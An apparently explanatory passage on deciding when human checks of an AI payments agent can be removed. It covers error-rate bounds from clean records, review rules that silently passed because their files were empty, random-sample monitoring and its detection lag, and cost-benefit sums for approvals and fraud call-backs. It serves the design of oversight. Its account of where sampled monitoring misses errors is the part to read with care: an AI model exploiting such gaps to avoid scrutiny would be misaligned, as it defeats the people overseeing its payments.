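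A new kind of case also needs its own count. Suppose 2% of invoices have a changed bank account. A record of 500 invoices without an error then includes only about ten of them, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% on changed accounts. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too rough for so few cases.) For the first invoice in a foreign currency, there are no earlier cases of that kind to count.

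### Removing a check

A check that never finds anything may be broken rather than unnecessary. When the ZTE team examined its earlier system, 7 of the 12 files of review rules were empty, so those seven reviews passed automatically. Before removing a check, a company should plant known errors to confirm that the check can catch them, and then count the real errors that only this check catches.

When a company removes a routine check, it should still apply that check to a random sample of outputs. Samani and Atkeson point out that a system gets feedback only on the outputs it checks, so without a sample nobody would notice if the model got worse. The smaller the sample, the more damage occurs before anyone notices. If reviewers check 5% of payments and recognise every error they see, the agent will have made 20 wrong payments, on average, by the time they catch one. This may be acceptable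 for small sums, but a sample can't serve as the final control on large or irreversible payments.

The decision then depends on whether the check saves more than it costs. Suppose 20,000 of the company's invoices each year are for less than $1,000, match their purchase orders and go to accounts that haven't changed for a year. A careful audit of 3,000 of them finds no errors, so at most about 20 a year are wrong, for a total of less than $20,000. Approving all 20,000 at 33 seconds each takes about 183 hours, which costs $9,200 at $50 an hour. An approver who catches half of the errors would save less than $10,000. Even at the highest error rate consistent with the audit, approval would save barely more than it costs, so the company could reasonably check only a sample instead.

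A ten-minute call-back for a changed account costs about $8, and the forged invoice would cost $48,200. The call is worth making if more than about one changed account in 5,800 is fraudulent. A clean record of a few hundred invoices could not show that fraud is rarer than that, so it does not justify removing the call.
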